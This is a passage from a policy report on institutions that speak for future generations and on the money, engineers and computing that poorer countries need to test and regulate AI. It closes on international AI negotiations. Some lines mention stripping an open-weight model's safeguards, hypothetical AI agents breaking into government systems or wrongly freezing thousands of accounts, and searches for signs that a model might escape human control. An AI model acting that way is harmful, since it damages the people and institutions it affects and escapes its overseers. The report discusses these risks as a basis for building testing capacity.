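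Kenya's 2010 constitution has some of the more practical wording. It gives everyone the right to have the environment protected for present and future generations, and requires the state to share the burden of public borrowing fairly between them. Anyone may go to court over the environmental right without proving that someone has suffered a loss. This helps future generations because such cases are normally brought by victims, and people who have not been born cannot go to court.

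The best-known case of this kind is *Oposa v. Factoran*, from the Philippines. In 1990 a group of children, represented by their parents and the lawyer Antonio Oposa, asked a court to make the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, cancel the country's timber licences and issue no more. They sued on behalf of their own generation and those not yet born. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 1993 the Supreme Court held that the children could represent later generations and that courts could enforce the constitutional right to a "balanced and healthful ecology".

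The ruling cancelled no licences. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial so that the logging companies could defend themselves, and the children's side never pursued it. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called the case a Pyrrhic victory, noting that the government had already been cutting the number of licences. He also argued that the children could have sued in their own right, so the court didn't need to say anything about the unborn. The ruling had a clearer effect on procedure, as in 2010 the Supreme Court adopted rules that let any Filipino citizen sue to enforce environmental law on behalf of "generations yet unborn".

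In April 2018, Colombia's Supreme Court declared the Colombian Amazon a holder of legal rights. It agreed with the plaintiffs, 25 children and young adults supported by the legal organisation Dejusticia, that deforestation in the Amazon threatened their future through climate change. The court gave the government four months to draw up a plan against deforestation and five months to agree an "intergenerational pact" with the plaintiffs, scientists and affected communities. It also ordered towns in the region to revise their land-use plans.

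A year later, Dejusticia reported that the government had largely failed to comply. Official figures show that Colombia lost about 197,000 hectares of forest in 2018 and 79,000 in 2023, but the loss rose again to about 114,000 in 2024. Observers mostly credit the earlier decline to a new government and to armed groups that temporarily stopped forest clearing on land they controlled. The ruling gave campaigners something to hold the government to, but it would be hard to show that the ruling alone saved much forest.

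In a similar case in Brazil, opposition parties asked the Supreme Court to stop President Jair Bolsonaro's government from dismantling its environmental agencies. Verfassungsblog reports that in 2022 the judge in charge wanted the government to produce a plan against deforestation within 60 days, but a colleague appointed by Bolsonaro paused the proceedings. By the time the full court ruled in 2024, voters had replaced the government, and the new one had brought back the old plan against deforestation. The court ordered it to carry out that plan.

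Some courts in rich countries have been no bolder. Norway's Supreme Court accepted that the country's clause has legal force but set a very high threshold for enforcing it. Germany's constitutional court was more willing to act, and in 2021 it struck down part of a climate law because the law left most of the hard cuts in emissions until after 2030, when they would have forced severe restrictions on people. In effect, the court treated a decision that would take away people's future options as a present violation of their rights.

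*Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* objects to giving rights to people who don't exist yet, and argues that constitutions can protect them through the duties of the state. The German and Colombian cases support this to some extent, since the plaintiffs were living people who won partly because they would still be alive when the damage came.

### Commissioners and ombudsmen

A commissioner for future generations can start an inquiry without waiting for somebody to sue, as a court must. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) finds that most offices of this kind cannot make binding decisions. They do research, publish reports, bring officials together and try to persuade them.

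Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies, comment on bills and ask for enough time to prepare his opinion. Because a delay can defeat a bill, some members felt he had something close to a veto. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and critics complained about the office's cost and interference.

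Hungary's commissioner for future generations, who started work in 2008, could investigate complaints, intervene in court cases and press for the suspension of decisions that harmed the environment. In 2012 a new constitution merged the office with those of the other specialist ombudsmen. A deputy ombudsman now represents future generations and still investigates, proposes laws and takes part in lawsuits, but according to Verfassungsblog this office is weaker than the original.

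John and MacAskill conclude from these two cases that offices with a veto or similar powers are too partisan to survive an election, so reformers should begin with offices that have modest powers. Wales seems to confirm this. A 2015 law created its Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations that they must answer in public, but can't fine them or block their decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped the project in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. The same year, a judge refused to let campaigners use the 2015 law to challenge a school closure, because the duties in the law were too vague and general.

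Three cases can't establish much, however. The Labour Party led the Welsh government throughout the commissioner's first ten years, so the office faced no change of ruling party. Hungary's government was merging or weakening many independent bodies at the time, and might have done the same to an office with no powers.

### Committees, foresight units and regional councils

A parliament can also give its own members the task of representing future generations. In Finland, the government sends parliament a report on the country's future once in each term, and a permanent Committee for the Future replies. Because the committee rarely handles bills, it can think more freely than other committees, but it is also easier to ignore.

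Chile's Senate has had a committee on the challenges of the future since 2011, and it helped to create a right that a court has enforced against a foreign technology company. The committee promoted a constitutional amendment, adopted in 2021, that protects people's brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had led the work, then sued Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain signals. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. But Girardi was unusually determined, and he was both the author of the right and the first person to use it. A committee without someone like him might have achieved much less.

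SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* lists the Futures Caucus in Kenya's Senate among promising new developments. A caucus is usually an informal group of members who share an interest. It can raise a subject that a busy committee would overlook, but it normally can't summon a minister, and it may fade when its leading members lose their seats.

Foresight units employ specialists to study what might happen and warn the rest of government. John and MacAskill credit Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures with making civil servants more receptive to warnings about unlikely disasters. In the United States, the Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. Congress closed the office even though 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey had rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis found that its work on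 synthetic fuels had helped save around $60 billion. To protect such units, John and MacAskill propose letting them choose their own subjects and having professional associations, not politicians, select the researchers. Parliament might also be required to read the units' reports and respond.

They also propose futures assemblies, in which between 50 and 250 randomly chosen citizens would be paid roughly a legislator's salary to advise the government on behalf of future generations for about two years. Members would not have to please campaign donors or seek re-election. No country has tried this, though Ireland has used a temporary citizens' assembly on subjects including abortion and climate change. Random selection is possible in poorer places too. In 2014, researchers held Uganda's first deliberative polls, in which random samples of residents in two rural districts discussed local problems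 such as crowded land and natural disasters.

The Nigerian organiser's proposal for advisory councils in regional bodies has a partial precedent in the African Union, which has had a panel of experts on emerging technologies since 2016. The panel's first reports covered drones for farming, gene drives against malaria and small electricity grids. A panel like this can give 55 member states advice that few could afford on their own, though each government remains free to ignore it.

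### The UN Declaration on Future Generations

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). It contains thirteen pledges, on subjects such as peace, education and migration, and nine ways of carrying them out, such as using foresight, assessing the future effects of policies and preparing for global shocks. The declaration does not mention AI or human extinction, but one pledge is to use new technologies while reducing their risks through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance", with more help for developing countries to build their capacity.

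The Declaration is a political commitment, so nobody can take a government to court for breaking it. States promised to safeguard future people's "needs and interests", but they only "took note" of the Secretary-General's plan to appoint a special envoy for future generations, a diplomatic phrase that neither supports nor rejects the plan. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* overstated both points, reporting that states had acknowledged the rights of future generations and recommended an envoy to speak for them. States also committed to meet during the General Assembly's eighty-third session, which begins in 2028, to review what they have done.

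Four months before the summit, the Blavatnik School of Government (2024) warned that implementation "will not be automatic" and would need an envoy and a forum where countries could compare their experience. Tilbury (2026) reports in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that, weeks after the summit, a senior UN official said the appointment of an envoy was weeks away. In March 2025, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres promised one "later this year". That June, the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. The United Nations now describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of its finances and continuing reforms.

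Smaller efforts have continued. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, reports that the UN has planned a network of staff in its agencies to promote long-term thinking, and that Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of governments that support the Declaration. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations, with a progress report due in early 2028. IISD, a think tank that follows such negotiations, reports that some governments gave examples at a UN meeting in July 2026 of how they were applying the Declaration at home. It is less clear whether the Declaration has changed any of these governments' decisions.

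### Could these devices handle AI?

Deforestation takes years and happens in a known place, usually under the authority of the government being sued, whereas an AI system can fail overnight because of a decision made in another country. *Oposa v. Factoran* took more than three years to establish only that the children could sue. Colombia's Supreme Court ruled about ten weeks after the young plaintiffs filed, because they used a fast procedure for protecting basic rights in which the first judge must decide within ten days. That is quick for a court, but the fraud-detection agent in the earlier mobile-money example could freeze thousands of accounts in an afternoon.

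| Device | Where it could help with AI | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional clause | Challenging a surveillance system or contract that later governments could not undo | Stopping a failure already under way |
| Commissioner | Asking why nobody has a plan for an AI failure in hospitals | Getting records from a foreign developer |
| Parliamentary committee | Preparing a law before a technology is common | Following models that change every few months |
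| Foresight unit | Warning ministries about likely new capabilities | Making a ministry act on the warning |
| Regional council | Sharing scarce experts among small countries | Ordering anyone to do anything |

Institutions that represent future generations mostly put pressure on their own country's government, not on the foreign companies that build advanced AI. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* (2022), an earlier draft of their chapter, distinguishes targeted reforms from broad ones, and urgent reforms from patient ones. A commissioner for future generations is a broad and patient reform, while a duty officer who can switch off a faulty AI system is a targeted and urgent one. A country that can afford only one of them should probably hire the duty officer.

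The older devices are more useful against slow harms that become hard to reverse. Suppose a government wants to sign a twenty-year contract with a foreign company for a national facial recognition system. Under the contract, the company could keep the data, and it would be very expensive for the government to leave. Without predicting what AI will be able to do in 2046, a court that followed the German reasoning could ask whether the contract takes away choices that later citizens ought to have.

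Governments could raise the same question earlier and more cheaply with an impact statement. John and MacAskill want legislators to publish an assessment of any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. They cite a bill in the British House of Lords that would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead. For AI, a 25-year forecast would be mostly guesswork, and officials might copy it from one project to the next. It would be more useful to ask whether a later government could cancel the system, recover its data and find staff who still know how to do the work without it, and an auditor could check the answers within a week.

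### Who chose the guardians?

A commissioner for future generations claims to speak for people who can't contradict her. She might say they would want strict limits on AI, or that they would want the growth AI could bring, and no election would show that she was wrong. Schmidt and Barrett point out that, on common accounts, a government has the right to rule because citizens consent to it, because it follows fair democratic procedures, or because it can justify its laws to the people who live under them. An official who overrides voters for the sake of future generations seems to meet none of these conditions.

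Schmidt and Barrett are wary of the argument that very high stakes can justify unusual powers, as many people accepted during the COVID-19 pandemic. The far future will always seem important, so the emergency would never end, and a ruler with permanent emergency powers is one of longtermists' greatest fears. Schmidt and Barrett also cite a study that found a strong positive correlation between democracy and how well governments look after later generations. Democracies tend to be richer, which may explain part of the correlation, but the study does not support the idea that authoritarian rulers plan better for the future.

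Another answer appeals to democracy. If everyone affected by a decision, or everyone bound by it, should have a say in it, leaving out future people looks undemocratic. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman replies that the living do not really rule over future people, who can repeal any law they dislike. He is right about most laws, but his reply is much weaker when a decision is hard to reverse, such as allowing an AI-assisted dictatorship to establish itself or letting a state lose the ability to run its own tax system. The case for giving future people a voice is therefore strongest for the few choices they could not undo.

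A sceptic may add that such offices are unnecessary if voters care about the future, because they will elect people who protect it, and doomed if voters don't care, because they will abolish the office. But people often put off things they want, which is why many let an employer deduct pension contributions from their pay. An office that can make officials explain themselves but can't overrule them reminds voters about the future and leaves the decision with them. The Welsh commissioner works roughly this way.

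John and MacAskill eventually want something much stronger, a second chamber of parliament that is devoted to future generations and must consent to every law. Its members would be randomly chosen citizens whose pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. John and MacAskill admit that the idea is speculative and that no modern country has the culture to support it. It also faces a problem they describe themselves, because the pensions would motivate members only if they trusted governments forty years in the future to pay them.

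### Can a fragile state keep such an office?

Israel and Hungary gave up or weakened their commissioners within a few years, even though both countries had working parliaments and paid civil servants. A poorer state with frequent changes of power may find it harder to keep one. In 1999, under a deal with the World Bank over an oil pipeline, Chad passed a law that put a tenth of its oil royalties and dividends into a fund for future generations. The government abolished the fund in 2006, when it was facing rebels and short of money. The World Bank suspended its loans, then compromised, and eventually withdrew from the project.

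Niger went further and put its fund in the constitution. According to Verfassungsblog, the International Monetary Fund had urged it to do so. Soldiers who seized power in 2023 suspended the constitution. Both countries had made their commitments after outsiders pressed for them, and people there had too little reason or power to defend them.

A new office could also take trained people away from regulators that already have too few. Ministries have limited time, and answering a commissioner's requests for information would leave them less time for those of the data protection authority and the auditor. The office could also become a case of isomorphic mimicry, where it has the staff and resources of a working institution but ministries ignore its letters.

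Supporters can reply that existing institutions could represent future generations. Most countries already have an auditor-general who can demand documents and who reports to parliament. Two people in that office could examine each large AI contract and publish a page on how the government would get out of it. A human rights commission could take complaints about surveillance systems, and an existing parliamentary committee could hold one hearing a year on what might go wrong. The auditor's office would remain even if a later government lost interest in future generations. Averchenkova and colleagues likewise find that no single reform is enough, and recommend building support gradually through successful examples and well-known champions.

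Under this approach, auditors may treat the new task as a formality because they have other work. The approach also needs money at the start, and SOIF wants funders to give seed money to projects in the Global South that apply the Declaration. Parliament and the funder could agree before the first payment on the year when the national budget will take over the salaries, so that the project doesn't end up like the ministry with its three inspectors.

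## Money, skilled people and computing power

A parliament and a foreign funder need to know what an AI unit would cost before they can agree on who will pay its salaries. Debates about AI in poorer countries often start with computing power, the chips and data centres that models run on. A government needs a great deal of it to build its own frontier model, but far less if it only wants to test and regulate other people's models. In that case, good engineers will probably be harder to get than computing power.

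### Skilled people

A small testing unit might need five engineers who can run an evaluation and interpret the result, along with lawyers and people who know how hospitals and banks work. Even five engineers may be hard to hire, because almost every other employer wants them too. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and large technology companies offer them salaries and equipment that employers in poorer countries struggle to match. The estimate is global and includes French researchers who move to California, so it doesn't show how many specialists Ghana or Peru has lost.

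*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) puts Africa's share of AI research papers at under 5%, although about 18% of the world's people live there. The United States has an estimated 50% to 60% of the top AI researchers. There seems to be no comparable count of officials who can interpret a model evaluation.

The shortage of skilled people begins at school. In low- and middle-income countries, about 70% of children cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of 10, according to Okolo and Raji, and many universities lack specialised teachers and up-to-date courses. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 66% in high-income ones. These averages matter more in a country of a million people than in India, where even a tiny fraction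 of the population is a lot of engineers.

In countries with many engineers, the problem is instead that governments must compete with private employers to hire them. Job advertisements that ask for generative AI skills rose ninefold between 2021 and 2024, and the World Bank finds that one in five of them is in a middle-income country. A ministry in Brasília therefore competes for these workers with banks in São Paulo as well as companies in California.

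Suppose a ministry pays an engineer $30,000 a year, while a local bank offers $50,000 and a foreign company offers $120,000 for remote work. If three in ten of the ministry's engineers leave each year, they stay for 3.3 years on average. If each needs nine months of training, the ministry spends more than a fifth of its engineering salaries on people who are still learning. Halving the departures would halve that share, so a pay rise that keeps more engineers may recover part of its cost.

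Emigration can also increase the supply of skilled people at home, because more students train for a profession that might take them abroad. The economists Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that when the United States admitted more foreign nurses, the Philippines gained nine newly licensed nurses for each one who emigrated. But Philippine nursing schools could expand quickly to meet the demand. Few universities in poorer countries have enough people to teach AI evaluation, so the same is unlikely to happen soon in this field.

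Fellowships are the main attempt to fill the gap so far. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI. Carreras con Impacto mentors Latin American students interested in global catastrophic risks, and AI Safety Asia trains Asian officials. ILINA's researchers led the work on Africa-centric evaluations described earlier, so the programme has clearly helped some people do research. It is less clear whether such programmes supply governments with staff, and no independent study seems to have followed their graduates for several years.

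A funder could ask how many of a fellowship's graduates work for a public body in their own country five years later. If a fellowship costs $15,000 per person and three of its 20 fellows join the government, the funder has spent $100,000 for each new official. That is enough to raise an existing engineer's salary by $20,000 a year for five years. If ten join, the cost falls to $30,000 each and the fellowship looks like good value.

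Singapore has long paid for students' degrees in return for several years of public service. A country could do the same for AI engineers, although a foreign employer can hire them away by repaying the scholarship. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests incentives for graduates to stay and ways for emigrants to contribute from abroad. An engineer who has moved to Toronto could review a test plan for her home country in an evening, but she couldn't take charge there when a hospital system fails.

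### Where the computing power is

The Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu examined the public cloud services of nine large American, Chinese and European companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 clusters of data centres, of which 132, in only 33 countries, had specialised AI chips. In 24 of those countries, the chips are powerful enough to train models, while the other nine have only chips suited to inference, which means running a trained model. Of the 33, Brazil is the only country in South America and South Africa is the only one in Africa. Other countries may still have AI chips, because the researchers did not count smaller local providers.

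The location of the chips can matter for regulation. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, discusses "compute governance", in which a state uses its authority over data centres on its territory to control what companies do with AI there. A government with no such data centres can't order one to stop training a dangerous model, whatever its laws are.

The World Bank's figures on data centres that rent out space show how computing of all kinds is distributed. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of these centres' capacity, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Sub-Saharan Africa, with 16% of the world's people, had about 1%.

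Governments have since announced many projects to catch up, usually under the name "sovereign AI". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines this as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough control over data, computing, models and safety. In practice, it ranges from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign companies.

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, lists 185 sovereign AI projects as of June 2026. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. But ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. The American company Nvidia supplies the chips for at least 45% of the infrastructure projects, so a country that builds its own data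 centre to avoid American cloud companies still tends to rely on American chips.

Africa's projects are small by comparison. Cassava Technologies plans five data centres on the continent with support from Nvidia and Google, but The Decoder reports that the company itself expects them to meet only a fraction of Africa's needs. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a shared computing centre, which is intended to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year. That comes to about $14,000 per user, so sharing gives researchers access to equipment they could not afford alone.

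Electricity limits how far Africa can expand its computing power. About 600 million Africans, or 43% of the population, had no electricity in 2022, and Effoduh and colleagues cite an estimate that connecting everyone by 2030 would cost about $25 billion a year. A large data centre needs power day and night, so a government may have to choose between supplying it and supplying homes. Some data centre operators build their own supply, and the largest in South Africa is building a 120-megawatt solar farm. Power is much less of an obstacle to testing AI, because a server with eight advanced chips draws about 10 kilowatts, which a small generator can provide.

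### Training a model and testing one

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that the most expensive training runs will reach $1 billion by 2027. A regulator doesn't have to train models, even though these costs make advanced AI look out of reach for a poor country.

According to CNAS, a group led by SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days to complete the first and longest stage of training A.X K1, a South Korean model. That is 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $5 million to $8 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

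The finished model has 519 billion parameters, which take up 519 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Each chip holds 140 gigabytes, so four chips can barely hold the model and eight leave room to run it. Renting eight chips for a month, or 5,760 chip-hours, would cost testers about $17,000. Training the model would cost at least 300 times as much.

A closed model can be even cheaper to test, because it runs on the developer's servers. If the developer charges $10 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, a test with 10,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each costs $200. An agent that works for hours might use a million tokens on one task, so a thousand such tasks would cost $10,000. Searching hard for a dangerous ability costs more, because testers have to try many prompts and tools and may need to retrain the model. Even so, a ministry could buy the computing for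 a useful test for no more than the price of a few cars.

An institution that tests advanced AI should usually rent its chips. An eight-chip server might cost $300,000. If the testers need it for four months a year, renting would cost about $69,000 a year, so buying would take more than four years to pay off, even before electricity and repairs, and by then the server would be old. The World Bank likewise recommends renting for experiments and intermittent work, and buying for steady workloads or strict legal requirements. For example, a health ministry that can't send patient records abroad might have to buy a server or use a national university's machines.

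### What open-weight models make possible

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A government willing to wait can therefore download a model nearly as capable as the best closed ones and study it without asking anyone's permission. Testers can keep a copy unchanged, remove the model's safeguards, or retrain it on local languages for a fraction of the cost of building a new one.

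A downloaded model is also harder to take away. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was fear that Washington had a "kill switch" over AI. If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, no foreign government can shut the model off by closing an account, though the hospital might still struggle to replace its chips. A country that needs new open-weight models also depends on developers continuing to release them. Of the 25 government-backed projects that disclosed, publicly or to CNAS's researchers, which model they had adapted, 14 had used Meta's Llama.

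Testing an open-weight model reveals little about the closed model a ministry has bought. The two may fail in different languages or respond differently to the same trick, and the closed product has filters and monitoring that the testers never see. The four-month figure is also an average over many abilities, so an open-weight model could match the frontier at writing but be a year behind at finding software flaws.

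A short lag between closed models and downloadable ones also gives a country's defenders little time to prepare. If a closed model becomes good at hacking banks in January, criminals might be able to download a similar one by May. A central bank that takes a year to buy new security software would be eight months late even if it started in January. It should start when the closed model appears, using foreign test results, and limit its own experiments to the systems its banks run.

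### Money promised and money paid

Announcements about AI funding combine plans, pledges and money already spent. CNAS warns that its own investment totals include all three, because governments often don't distinguish between them in their documents.

| Source of money | Headline figure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN capacity fund | $3 billion | A proposal with a target |
| Gates Foundation | $1 billion over two years | A pledge from September 2026 |
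| AI4D, a British and Canadian aid partnership | About $78 million | Cape Town's $4.2 million grant is one part |
| India's national AI programme | About $1.25 billion over five years | More than 38,000 chips in service |

India can pay for much of what it needs, but the least developed countries mostly can't. In 2024, 84% of them had no national AI strategy, according to a United Nations report that sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Expected returns in the lowest two tiers are too low for private investors, so the report suggests that these countries combine a small amount of local computing with rented cloud services, and pay for both from taxes, philanthropy or aid.

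To leave the lowest tier, a country is supposed to acquire a minimum of computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. All four would help a regulator, but a country could have them and still be unable to inspect a product or order its removal. A fund that measured success by these four resources might spend heavily on developing chatbots and very little on hiring inspectors.

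A UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund in September 2024. In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres sent member states the report on financing, and then said he would soon begin consultations on a fund. The options he listed included philanthropy, cheap loans, computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships, according to a United Nations text of his remarks. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, UN Geneva (2026) reported. On 23 November he was still describing the fund as something he had proposed, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). More than two years after the recommendation, poor countries still cannot use money from the fund to hire engineers.

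### A budget for twelve people

The following budget is for a testing and advisory unit in a middle-income country with wages roughly like Kenya's. All prices are assumptions. The engineers earn more than the $30,000 in the earlier example because the unit has to keep them.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five engineers | $50,000 each | $250,000 |
| Director | | $70,000 |
| Two lawyers, a health specialist and a finance specialist | $35,000 each | $140,000 |
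| Incident officer and administrator | $30,000 and $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Pensions and insurance | 20% of pay | $102,000 |
| Rented chips | Eight chips for four months | $69,000 |
| Use of closed models | Paid by the token | $80,000 |
| Local test cases | Fees for nurses, translators and other experts | $120,000 |
| Training and travel | | $80,000 |
| Office, equipment and backup power | | $100,000 |
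| Reserve | 10% | $106,000 |
| Total | | $1,167,000 |

Pay and benefits take up just over half the budget, while chips and closed models take about 13%. Doubling the computing would raise the total by 14%, and paying each engineer $120,000 to match the foreign company would raise it by 40%. Free computing from a donor would therefore cover one of the smaller expenses of such a unit.

Canada launched its AI safety institute in 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or about 7 million US dollars a year. That is six times the budget above, and some of it pays for research outside government. A unit with the smaller budget could check products in local conditions and advise ministries before they sign contracts. It couldn't also run a large research programme or study every new frontier model, so it would have to rely on institutes like Canada's for much of that work.

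A unit's annual cost of $1.17 million is just under 0.001% of Kenya's annual output. It is about 0.14% of São Tomé and Príncipe's, which is a strong reason for that country to share a unit with others. The UN's $3 billion target would pay for a unit in each of 130 countries for nearly twenty years.

The unit's annual budget would save about 233 lives if it were spent on health aid instead, at the $5,000 per life used earlier. The unit might match that in a good year by stopping a national health service from using a badly faulty diagnostic tool. In most years it would probably find smaller faults, and its value would depend on how much it reduced the chance of a rare disaster.

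### Who sets the priorities

The Gates Foundation's $1 billion pledge allots about $400 million to education, $400 million to health, $100 million to agriculture and $100 million to data in neglected languages, according to *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, a summary of an Associated Press report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That leaves nothing for regulators or independent testing, although Gates warned that people could use AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The language data would help testers, and a health programme may well check its own tools, but a regulator that wants to investigate those tools needs other funding.

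Longtermist funders could err by paying engineers to look for signs that a model might escape human control while nobody examines the software used in clinics. A country can protect itself by writing its own work plan first and then inviting funders to pay for parts of it. This is easier for a ministry with several possible donors than for one with a single offer.

Companies influence what people learn about AI. Google's programmes have reportedly taught digital skills to nearly 8 million people in Latin America since 2017. Effoduh and colleagues write that Google's laboratory in Accra prompted Ghanaian universities to update their courses. Both are useful, and few governments could have paid for training on that scale. But a company has little reason to teach officials how to find faults in its products or negotiate a lower price.

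Computing credits from a cloud company create a more direct conflict. Staff build their tests on that company's system, and when the credits run out, moving elsewhere means rewriting software and perhaps paying to transfer data. Cai and Guan want cooperation agreements to include clauses against such lock-in. A unit should also avoid using a developer's credits to test that developer's own models. Several companies could instead pay into a common pool that an independent board distributes.

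Foreign governments have interests too. The UAE sells AI infrastructure abroad and has an AI initiative for Africa, and Chinese and UN bodies also train officials. In a white paper, the Emirates Foundation and a UAE envoy sensibly urge philanthropists to fund independent evaluation, and point out that institutions take a decade to build while most grants last one to three years (Khaleej Times, *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI*, 2026). An official trained at the UAE's expense may still find it awkward to reject an Emirati company's bid.

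A three-year grant for the twelve-person unit would cost $3.5 million, and when it ended the finance ministry would have to cover the full annual cost of $1.17 million or dismiss the staff. The funder could instead pay the full cost for three years, then 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% over the next four. This would raise the funder's total to $5.8 million, but the government's share would grow by a fifth of the unit's budget each year from the fourth year, until it paid for everything in the eighth. The government could also charge companies a fee when they sell AI to public bodies, as many medicines regulators charge drug companies. The fees would need to go into the general budget, so that the unit doesn't lose income by rejecting a product.

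### A foreign-funded laboratory that lasted

Outside money has sometimes built public bodies that last. In 1936 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, set up a Yellow Fever Research Institute in Entebbe, Uganda, where scientists discovered the Zika virus in 1947. A regional body took over the institute in 1950. After the East African Community collapsed in 1977, the institute became the Uganda Virus Research Institute, a public body under the health ministry. In 2022 its laboratory confirmed an Ebola outbreak.

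The institute survived independence, dictatorship and civil war, and it proved useful against diseases its founders had never heard of. An AI unit might likewise prove most useful against a danger that nobody has yet described. But the institute is only one success, and other foreign-funded laboratories may have closed. Ninety years later, it still depends on foreign partners for much of its research. Its scientists can also collect blood samples in their own country, whereas an AI unit, however well funded, needs the developer's permission to look inside a closed model.

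## Influence in international AI negotiations

A government can require its AI developers to let outside testers examine their models, and a small country can press for such a requirement mainly by negotiating with other governments. Small countries had many chances to try in the summer of 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) recounts that within about six weeks, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met AI executives in France, the United Nations held its first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, and China hosted a large AI conference in Shanghai. Speakers at several of these meetings promised poorer countries a larger part in decisions. But attending the meetings does not guarantee a country any influence over what AI companies in California do.

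### A seat, a voice and an effect

Suppose the government of a small West African country has read about the Medicare breach and wants a new international rule. The rule would require any state that hosts a frontier developer to make that developer warn a foreign government within 72 hours of learning that one of its AI agents had broken into that government's systems.

To send a delegate who can speak in international AI negotiations, a country needs an invitation, a travel budget and an official whom its ministry can spare. One official may be too few, because meetings can overlap. On 7 July 2026, for example, the UN dialogue on AI governance, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society were all under way in Geneva.

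A country has influence in AI negotiations if other delegations have to respond to its proposals. Its delegate needs a written position that the other ministries have approved, because without one she can't commit her government to anything. She also needs an engineer to advise her and a lawyer who can redraft a clause overnight if, for example, an American official objects that a 72-hour deadline is too short to tell a break-in from a false alarm.

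A Global South country has an effect on an AI negotiation if the outcome differs from what would have happened without it. If the country wants a clause requiring developers to warn people harmed by their systems, for example, its delegate needs allies who will hold out for the clause, and something to offer or withhold. Even if the clause is adopted, the United States or China would have to turn it into domestic law, and someone would have to notice when a company ignored it. Researchers could use attendance lists to see which countries took part and successive drafts to see which contributed to the text. To find an effect, they would have to look at how quickly developers warned victims.

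At the AI for Good summit, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She was more hopeful about smaller groups of countries, which she said could act together before everyone agreed, as coalitions from several regions had done on climate change and human rights (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

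### Who belongs to which forum

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Debate, without binding anyone |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Assess evidence, without recommending policy |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Issue declarations |
| Network of AI safety institutes | A small group of mostly rich members, with Kenya the only one from Africa | Run joint tests and compare methods |
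| G7 | Seven rich democracies and their guests | Coordinate policy among its members |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Coordinate supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, led by China | Promote cooperation and access, once it is running |

The UN Dialogue is the most open of these. In an announcement carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN says that developing countries have full standing to shape the Dialogue's outcomes, "not as observers". The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session. Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 members as sitting at the same table, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The Dialogue's future is uncertain. The General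 Assembly gave the scientific panel three years, but it has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

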